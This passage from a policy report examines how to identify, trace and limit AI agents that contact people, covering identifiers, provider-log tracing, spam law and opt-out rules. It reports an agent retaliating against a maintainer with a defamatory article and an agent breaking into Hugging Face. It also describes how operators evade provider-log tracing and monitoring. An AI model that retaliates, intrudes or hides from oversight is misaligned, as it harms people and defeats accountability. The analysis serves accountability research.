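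Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code. According to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), he closed the request because the project requires a human who understands the new code to take part in any submission.

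The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* shows that the agent did not pose as a person, since the agent complained that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors."

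Shambaugh therefore knew that he was dealing with an AI, but he still had nobody to hold responsible. The agent had its own account on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison (2026) thought it was running on OpenClaw, which people install themselves, so there was no platform like iLands to complain to.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He had told the agent to look for projects, submit code and check for mentions of itself, and said he had neither asked for the article nor read it before it appeared. He apologised to Shambaugh, but the agent kept running for six days after publishing the article.

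Shambaugh's account and the public code request establish what the agent did. How independently it acted is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from its operator, who has a reason to play down his own part. 404 Media also warns that people have passed off human activity as the work of autonomous agents. Whether a person directed the agent matters for blame, but in either case Shambaugh could not tell whom to sue.

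The operator had also switched between models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. A provider that checked its own records might have found only harmless programming work.

### How an agent identifier would work

Every aircraft has a tail number that links it to its maintenance history. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose similar identifiers for AI systems. Each identifier would belong to one instance, which is roughly a single session with a single user. Suppose the tenant who wants her deposit back uses an agent that runs on a company's servers. The scheme might work like this:

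1. The company issues an identifier when the tenant starts the agent. One part identifies the AI system and the other identifies her instance of it.
2. The company links information to the identifier, such as the system's documentation and any earlier incidents. It may also keep a private record of the tenant's account.
3. The company signs the identifier digitally and ties it to each email. Others then cannot alter it unnoticed, forge one in the company's name or attach a copied one to a different agent's messages.
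4. The landlord's email software checks the signature and shows the landlord whatever information is open to recipients. The tenant's identity might be available only to a court or regulator.
5. If the agent starts a second agent to look up the landlord's address, the company gives the second agent its own identifier, with a link to the first.

The links between agents matter most when several agents contact people. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates many sub-agents, through different companies, to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the record of the call. After victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the first agent and then to the user. Jeff Sebo could also have used such links to learn whether the forty emails he received came from forty principals or from a few.

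The scheme's designers acknowledge that it has gaps. A user can break the link between sessions by pasting the contents of one into a new one. Recipients may ignore identifiers, and a genuine signature does not guarantee that the signed information is correct. If someone misuses another person's identifier, investigators may blame the wrong person. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials and would still let agents without identifiers use most services. But they name contact with humans as one of the uses where identifiers seem most justified.

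An identifier leads to a responsible person only if someone has checked who that person is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding, in which a company verifies the user's identity and then links it to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate, which lets a witness report a driver without knowing the driver's name.

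Neither step happens automatically when people run agents themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service that would issue identifiers to such agents, like the one that issues security certificates to websites, but operators who wanted to stay hidden could decline to use it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies renting out computing power could watch for large deployments instead. That might expose an operator running thousands of agents, but one running a single agent, like MJ Rathbun's, would hardly stand out.

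### What a verified telephone number proves

US telephone companies have used a related system since 2021. It is called STIR/SHAKEN, and its purpose is to stop callers from displaying numbers that are not theirs. The caller's telephone company attaches a digital signature to the call, and the recipient's company checks it. The signature comes in three grades:

- Full attestation means that the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
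- Partial attestation means that the company knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
- Gateway attestation means that the company knows only where the call entered its network.

Full attestation helps someone who gets a call from an agent. If a tenant's assistant calls from her number, as Google's Call for Me does for its users, the landlord has good reason to believe that the number belongs to whoever is responsible for the call. Investigators can also identify the telephone company that signed the call and ask it for the customer's details.

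The signature does not show that the caller is telling the truth. A dishonest debt collector who rents a number legally can get full attestation, and so can an AI that claims to be human. The system does not check the purpose of the call or the name that federal rules require callers to give at the start of an artificial-voice call. Some older telephone networks cannot carry the signature, so an honest caller's call may arrive without one.

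Email has a similar weakness. Mail services can check that a message came from the domain in the sender's address, but anyone can register a domain. June Barton's emails would presumably have passed this check, because Movchan seems to have controlled the domain they came from. An agent identifier could improve on both systems by linking a message to a particular agent and its operator, but it could not prove that the agent's stated purpose was its real one.

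### Standards in progress

Standards bodies are working on parts of this problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held sessions on agents at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. They covered how an agent proves that somebody authorised it and how to trace a task that one agent hands to another, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026).

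Flanagan distinguishes between identifying a piece of software, identifying one running copy of it, and showing that the copy has permission to do something. A hotel's booking system may need only proof that an agent has permission to spend $200, not the traveller's name. People whom an agent contacts without warning need to know whom it acts for. The landlord, for example, wants to know whose agent is emailing, not whether the tenant let it use her email account.

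The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles in October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles require each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it cannot change. NIST acknowledges current technology does not yet meet all ten.

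NIST's project began with agents that work inside organisations' own computer systems, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains. An employer can block unidentified agents from its network, but most people cannot do the same with their inboxes. The principles now also cover consumer uses, where telling people and agents apart remains an unsolved problem, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. Users often share their own passwords with agents, which makes this harder. If the tenant does this, the email service's records may show that she logged in and sent thirty messages without showing which ones the agent sent by itself.

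Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and was authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that would link every agent to an identified person or company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose that AI agents act through a new kind of corporation with identifiable human owners. An action would be legally recognised only if it had the corporation's digital certificate, which would be traceable to the owners.

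Both proposals need legislation, and Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough. The proposals suit contracts and payments better than unsolicited email, because a bank can reject a payment that lacks a certificate, while an insulting article or repeated reminders do harm whether or not the law recognises them as anyone's act.

### Tracing an agent through its provider's records

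Investigators could also trace agents that carry no identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that most capable agents send what they read to a model on a provider's servers, and the provider logs each request under a customer's account. But the provider cannot tell which request led to an abusive email, and the recipient cannot see the logs.

Their method connects the two. Suppose the landlord complains about emails from an unnamed agent. An authorised body, such as the police or an email company's abuse team, replies to the agent with an invented case number, and the agent passes the reply to its model. The authorised body then asks each model provider to search its logs for that number around the time of the reply. In the researchers' tests, providers could recover every such number from a conversation if the operator was not trying to hide.

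An operator who wants to hide can rewrite incoming messages before the model sees them. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues replace the code with a combination of traits in the reply, such as tone and habits of phrasing, and train software to recognise them. With five traits planted and three needed for a match, the software found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. When the operator had an AI rephrase every message, the software still found 83.1%. Operators who knew more about the method could evade it much more often, though their agents then worked somewhat less well.

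A small error rate can still implicate many innocent people. If 10,000 other conversations were active at the time, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting, with nine traits planted and six needed, would cut the false matches to about 20, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. The matches are a shortlist for people to investigate, and a provider should not suspend an account on that evidence alone. The test conversations were also synthetic, so error rates in real correspondence could be higher.

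This method might have worked on MJ Rathbun. The agent checked GitHub for mentions of itself, so an investigator could have planted a code in a comment there. Switching between providers would not have protected the operator if any provider that handled the comment had searched its logs. But the method identifies only an account, which may be under a false name, and it doesn't work if operators run models on their own computers.

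Large companies can also struggle to trace an agent. Chocron and colleagues describe how, in 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests, and the connection became clear only when the two investigations converged. A private person who gets abusive messages has far fewer ways to find out whose agent sent them.

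### Which senders a disclosure rule reaches

A disclosure rule works best on companies that sell under their own names. They can use ordinary software to attach a label, regardless of what the model would say on its own, and regulators know where to find them. Examples include Google, with its announced calls, and large retailers that use customer service agents.

Private people who use a commercial agent come next, because a rule like the EU's makes the provider responsible for disclosure. The tenant's agent can label its emails even if she doesn't know the law. The provider will often have her payment details, so a court could probably learn who she is even if the agent never named her. Disclosure is less reliable when a product lets users write their own instructions, because the tests suggest that giving a model a simple human persona may be enough to stop it from disclosing that it is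 an AI.

People who assemble an agent from open-source software and a provider's model are harder to reach. The operator of an agent called MJ Rathbun let it present itself as an AI but kept his own name secret. A rule requiring agents to disclose that they are AIs would have changed nothing. A duty to name the principal would have required him to reveal his name, but enforcing it would have required his providers' help.

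The operators most likely to commit fraud or harassment are those who run their own models under false names, and they will mostly ignore a disclosure rule. If people wrote the emails from Movchan's invented publicists, the rule may not cover them. Recipients should therefore not treat a missing label as evidence that a human is writing. A label is more reliable evidence that an AI is writing, because few people have a reason to pretend to be one.

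Much of the unwanted contact people complain about comes from senders against whom a rule can be enforced. The iLands agents and AI Village's agent, for example, were open about being AI, and recipients could identify the organisations that ran the platforms. A rule that covered operators as well as providers would also help against those who hide, once someone has traced them. The missing label would itself be a violation, so a regulator would not have to prove fraud or an intent to harass.

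## Whether recipients can make a disclosed sender stop

Marketers and debt collectors were sending people unwanted messages under their own names long before AI agents did. Lawmakers have tried to limit these messages with opt-outs, consent requirements, labels and caps on calls. These rules offer some evidence of what would help if disclosure alone does not.

### Commercial email in the United States and Europe

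The main US law on unsolicited email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. Congress found that unsolicited commercial email had grown from an estimated 7% of email traffic in 2001 to more than half, and that recipients spent time reviewing and discarding it, according to the U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). The Act still allows companies to email strangers without asking first, but recipients have a right to decline further commercial email "from the same source".

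The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act. A commercial email must have accurate sender details and an honest subject line, make clear that it is an advertisement, give a postal address and explain how to opt out. The sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out, and cannot charge for it or make people do more than send a reply or visit one web page. Each unlawful email can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, and both the company that sends it and the company whose product it promotes may be liable.

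The Act covers single emails as well as bulk mailings, so it applies to a pitch that an agent writes for one person. An iLands agent's offer to check an article for $20 is plainly advertising, so even the first email had to include a postal address and a way to opt out. It is less clear who had to provide them. The Act defines a sender as a "person" who initiates the message and whose product or service it promotes, and an agent is not legally a person. The user who created the agent might qualify, but perhaps not if they leave the agent to itself, as Wren's user reportedly does.

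PawLogic, which runs iLands, might also have initiated the emails. The Act exempts companies that merely relay mail, but only if "another person has identified the recipients". If an agent chose the recipients by itself, no person identified them, so PawLogic might not qualify for the exemption. A court would still have to decide whether an agent's services were PawLogic's own.

Under Article 13 of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, companies may use email or automated calling systems for direct marketing only if the recipient has agreed beforehand, with an exception for existing customers, according to EdLaw's *Unsolicited communications*. Marketing email must also not conceal who it is sent for. Companies cannot avoid the consent requirement by tailoring each message, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that it doesn't matter whether an advertisement goes to one person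 or many, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 25 November 2021, C-102/20, StWL Städtische Werke Lauf* explains.

In November 2025 the same court clarified that some newsletters do not need prior consent. That case concerned people who had registered for a free account with a Romanian publisher (Ravia and Hammer, 2025, *CJEU Clarifies Why Not All Unsolicited Newsletter Emails Require Prior Consent*). An agent writing to a stranger has no such relationship to rely on.

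If forty agents each send a sales pitch to the private address of a researcher in Lisbon, all forty emails probably violate the consent rule, even if they are honest. If the researcher lives in New York, all forty can be lawful as long as they carry the required notices. Neither law covers the tenant's demand for a deposit or the thank-you note to Rob Pike, because neither message advertises anything.

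### The FTC's study of advertising labels

The CAN-SPAM Act required the FTC either to plan a mandatory label for commercial email, such as "ADV" in the subject line, or to explain why it advised against one. The FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) drew on interviews with 30 people from 19 organisations and on 104 public comments. The agency also ordered nine internet providers, which together had over 60% of the market for consumer email accounts, to supply information about spam. Forty of the 47 industry comments opposed any label, while more than half of the 57 individuals who commented generally supported one.

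Twenty US states had already passed labelling laws, and the FTC found little sign that they had worked. Only California had successfully sued under its law, in a case that also involved other violations and ended in a $2 million penalty. In 2003, FTC staff found the label on just 2% of the emails they reviewed. In South Korea, many spammers wrote the label with irregular characters, such as "A*D*V*". Legislators banned the variations, but the amount of spam did not fall, so they later required an "@" sign as well.

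The commissioners voted 4 to 1 to submit a report advising against a label on email advertisements, according to the FTC. They expected honest companies to use the label and fraudulent spammers to ignore it, so a filter that removed labelled email would delete only the honest advertisements. They thought existing filters already sorted email more precisely. The hard part of enforcement was finding senders, and a label would not help investigators find those who left it off. The FTC preferred email authentication, which checks the sender's domain.

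The evidence from the states is weaker than it looks, because many of the senders may have had no duty to use a label. Only five of the twenty laws were in force when staff counted the labels. Fourteen dated from 2003, and the CAN-SPAM Act overrode them on 1 January 2004.

Commissioner Jon Leibowitz dissented because he thought the majority had focused on the wrong problem. He argued that Congress had wanted to make it easy for consumers to put off reading advertisements or delete them in bulk, even when honest companies had sent them. He cited a survey in which 82% of respondents considered unsolicited bulk email unwelcome even from a legitimate business. He also pointed out that legitimate marketers had opposed the label because they worried that people would not read labelled email.

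### AI labels that software can read

Leibowitz's argument fits AI agents better than the majority's. The majority mainly wanted to reduce fraudulent spam, but the complaints about iLands concern senders who were mostly open about being AI. The FTC itself expected law-abiding senders to comply.

The majority's point about existing filters is also less convincing for agents. Many filters in 2005 looked for words that often appeared in emails customers had reported as spam. An agent that writes a different message to every recipient gives such a filter less to learn from. A filter could still have caught the iLands emails by their domain, but if an agent writes from its user's ordinary Gmail account, a label may be the only reliable sign that an AI sent the message.

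An AI label is in one respect cruder than "ADV". The FTC objected that "ADV" divides all email into advertising and everything else. An AI label does not separate advertising from other messages at all, so a filter based on it would hide the tenant's demand along with the sales pitches.

A label with more detail would avoid this. Representatives of the Internet Engineering Task Force opposed labels in the subject line, and one of them set out the case in a draft, Malamud (2005), in *Policy Labeling Ineffective*. They told the FTC that if Congress insisted on a label, it should go in a separate header, which is a field that mail software reads. An agent's header could state:

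- that an AI sent the message without a person approving it;
- whether the principal is a business or a private individual;
- whether the message sells something, makes a legal claim or asks a question;
- whether the principal and the recipient already have a contract.

The landlord could then hide sales pitches from AI agents and still see messages about a tenancy. Standard codes would work in any language and leave less room for tricks like "A*D*V*". The header could only supplement the visible notice that the European Commission expects. Some senders would label a sales pitch as a legal claim, but a regulator could prove the label false by reading the email, which is much easier than proving that no person wrote it.

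US states may be unable to require such a header for commercial email. The CAN-SPAM Act overrides state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit falsity or deception. The header might therefore need an act of Congress or a voluntary standard. A general state law against bots that pose as humans would be less likely to be overridden than a detailed labelling rule for email.

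### Debt collection, where the sender may be in the right

Someone collecting a valid debt has good reason to contact the debtor more than once, and the US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act allows this within limits. According to the U.S. Code (2023), the Act prohibits calling people repeatedly "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass" and, as a separate violation, calling without meaningful disclosure of the caller's identity. Debt collectors therefore cannot excuse such repeated calls by giving their names, just as callers cannot under the federal harassment statute.

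In Regulation F, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has added numerical limits to the ban on repeated calls by debt collectors. Under *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a collector is presumed to comply if it calls a person about a particular debt no more than seven times in seven consecutive days and waits until the seventh day after any telephone conversation about the debt before calling again. A collector that exceeds either limit is presumed to violate the ban.

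Evidence can overturn either presumption. For example, seven calls in a single day may be harassment even if the collector makes no others that week. Anyone weighing such evidence under the rule must assume that collectors intend the natural consequences of what they do. A similar assumption for AI agents would fill a gap in harassment law, because a principal could no longer avoid liability simply by saying that they had only wanted a result.

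The limits are still in force. Lund's *Debt collectors must include a clear opt-out notice in every text* describes the call limit as in force and reports that the official online text of Regulation F was current through 22 October 2026. The CFPB's latest published agenda includes a proposal about which large debt collectors it supervises, but no change to the limits, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

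The tenant is not bound by Regulation F, which covers companies that collect debts for others. It is still a useful yardstick for the thirty contacts about her deposit. If her agent telephoned the landlord under these limits, the outcome would depend on how the landlord responded:

- If the landlord never answers, the agent can call once a day and make all thirty calls in thirty days.
- If the landlord discusses the deposit every time, the agent can call only once a week and makes the thirtieth call on day 204.
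- If the landlord says "stop calling" in the first conversation, the agent cannot call again.

Emails do not count towards the seven, but a broader rule prohibits any conduct whose natural consequence is to harass. The CFPB says a collector who sends numerous texts a day for several days to someone who does not respond is likely breaking this rule. The tenant's last emails come close to that example, since the tenant sent several a day to a landlord who was not replying, but the demand letter and four reminders over two weeks do not. California's harassment law, by contrast, would require the landlord to prove substantial emotional distress.

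Debtors can also refuse contact by telephone, email or text, or at a particular address. Lund reports that every collection email or text must explain how to opt out, and that a reply such as "stop" is enough. The collector can still use other means, such as a letter. This arrangement suits a dispute in which the sender may be right. The landlord could end the emails without escaping the claim, because the tenant could still post a letter or sue.

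From 1 January 2027, New York City will have a stricter limit, allowing debt collectors only three contacts per account in any seven days, with calls, texts and emails counted together, according to the National Law Review's *NYC's SHIELD Debt Collection Rule*. A collector would need at least 64 days to make thirty contacts. A combined count makes particular sense for AI agents, because they can switch from email to telephone as soon as they reach a limit on email.

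Both rules count contacts per debt, not per person. The CFPB explains that a collector collecting three debts from one consumer can make 21 unanswered calls in a week and still be presumed to comply. Similarly, a landlord who kept ten tenants' deposits could receive 70 calls a week from ten agents, even if no agent called more than seven times.

### Which agents a refusal covers

Suppose the landlord tells the tenant's agent to stop, and it does. A week later the tenant, who still wants her deposit, starts a new agent with the same instruction. The new agent has no record of the landlord's request, so it writes to the landlord. Neither agent ignored a request it had received, and the tenant may not know that the landlord objected.

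Whoever writes the rules has to decide how far a refusal reaches. It could cover one agent, every agent acting for the same principal, or every agent on the same platform.

| A refusal covers | Refusals the landlord needs for one tenant's agents | Refusals Jeff Sebo needs for forty iLands agents | What the system must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | One for each agent, including new ones | Forty | The agent |
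| One principal | One | One for each user behind the agents | The person or company behind each agent |
| One platform | One, which also blocks other tenants' agents there | One | The platform |

A refusal that covers only one agent is the easiest kind to carry out, but it is also the easiest to evade because a user can create another agent in minutes. The CAN-SPAM Act instead applies a refusal to the principal, the company behind the message. Once someone opts out, neither the company nor anyone knowingly acting on its behalf may send them more commercial email that the request covers, according to the U.S. Code. A car dealer with ten sales agents would have to stop all ten from sending that person such email.

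The Act also has gaps that agents could exploit. It treats a division of a company as a separate sender if the whole message is presented as coming from that division, so a recipient may have to refuse each division in turn. (The FCC's 2026 order on withdrawing consent similarly lets callers confine some refusals to one category of message.) An opt-out also covers only the address that received the email, and the Act counts someone with two addresses as two recipients. The tenant's agent found the landlord's second address by itself, so agents could easily evade a refusal tied to one address.

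Ten business days is also longer than software needs to process an opt-out, since an agent could check a list of refusals before every message and comply at once. If one company's agents were sending someone forty emails a week, about eighty more could lawfully arrive after the person opted out.

Refusals that cover a principal depend on an identifier that outlasts any single agent. For the tenant, such a system could work as follows:

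1. The provider gives the tenant's account an identifier, and every agent she starts carries it.
2. The landlord replies "stop". The provider records that the landlord has refused contact from that identifier, along with any of the landlord's addresses that it knows.
3. Before any of the tenant's agents sends a message, the provider's software checks the record and blocks messages to the landlord.
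4. The provider tells the tenant about the refusal, so that she can write a letter or go to court instead.

This works without showing the landlord the tenant's name, so recipients could still stop a principal who has good reason to stay anonymous. But the provider has to know when two accounts belong to one person. Otherwise the tenant could cancel the landlord's refusal, even by accident, by opening a new account. Researchers have proposed this kind of identity binding for agent identifiers.

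The refusal would also lapse if the tenant moved to another provider, unless the two providers shared their records. The CAN-SPAM Act bars senders from passing on the address of someone who has opted out, except to comply with the law. A shared list would be valuable to spammers because it would contain working addresses. Providers could reduce the risk of spammers using it by exchanging scrambled versions of the addresses. Software can check an address it already has against the scrambled versions, but cannot easily recover the original addresses from them.

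Recipients can refuse contact from a whole platform without anyone knowing who the principals are, provided the platform is recognisable, for example because all its agents send from one domain or carry its digital signature. Koebler reports that iLands' unsubscribe link already lets recipients refuse the whole platform.

Most people lose little by blocking iLands, because its agents mainly send offers that few recipients want. They would lose much more by blocking a provider whose agents write ordinary correspondence for millions of people. The landlord, for example, would lose messages from other tenants, plumbers and insurers. For such a provider, a platform-wide refusal would work better if it covered only sales pitches from strangers, though it would not stop agents that people run on their own computers.

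Even if every refusal were honored, each new principal could still send one message, and Kgomo points out that nobody can spare a moment for every plausible pitch. Limiting first messages requires another measure, such as a consent rule, a filter or a price for sending.

### Making senders pay or post a deposit

Proposals to put a burden on email senders are older than AI agents. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested making a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message, which would take almost no computing for one email but a lot for a million. In 2004 Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed that senders put down a deposit, which the recipient could keep if the message had wasted their time.

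A deposit changes which messages are profitable to send. Suppose an agent sells a $20 report and one recipient in 500 buys it. Each email earns 4 cents on average and costs 1 cent in computing to write, so the agent makes 3 cents per email. With a $1 deposit, the agent loses money if more than 3% of recipients keep the dollar. A flat fee of 5 cents would also make these emails unprofitable, but senders would have to pay it on welcome messages too.

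A deposit also depends less on identity than a refusal does, because a principal who returns under a new name has to deposit another dollar.

The main difficulty is that recipients gain by keeping the deposits. A landlord who is withholding a tenant's rental deposit might also keep the deposits on thirty emails asking for it back. Lawmakers or email providers could exempt messages about an existing contract, but somebody would then have to check that the contract was real. Some people might publish email addresses just to collect deposits from agents. A dollar per message also matters little to a company selling cars, but much more to an unemployed person whose agent writes to fifty employers. Email has no built-in way to take payments, so providers would have to agree on who held the money and settled disputes.

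One platform could try a simpler version on its own. iLands agents already hold token balances, with 1,000 tokens worth about $1. PawLogic could deduct 100 tokens whenever a recipient marked a message as unwanted, so that unwanted messages would cost an agent more than welcome ones. Three of them would cost 300 tokens, more than the 230 an agent spends on an average day.

An agent that wrote to Sebo only once would still pay little. Forty agents would lose ten cents each, and users could buy more tokens to cover it. PawLogic could instead raise the price with each email a person received from the platform in a week, so that the first cost very little and the fortieth cost more than most agents could earn from it.
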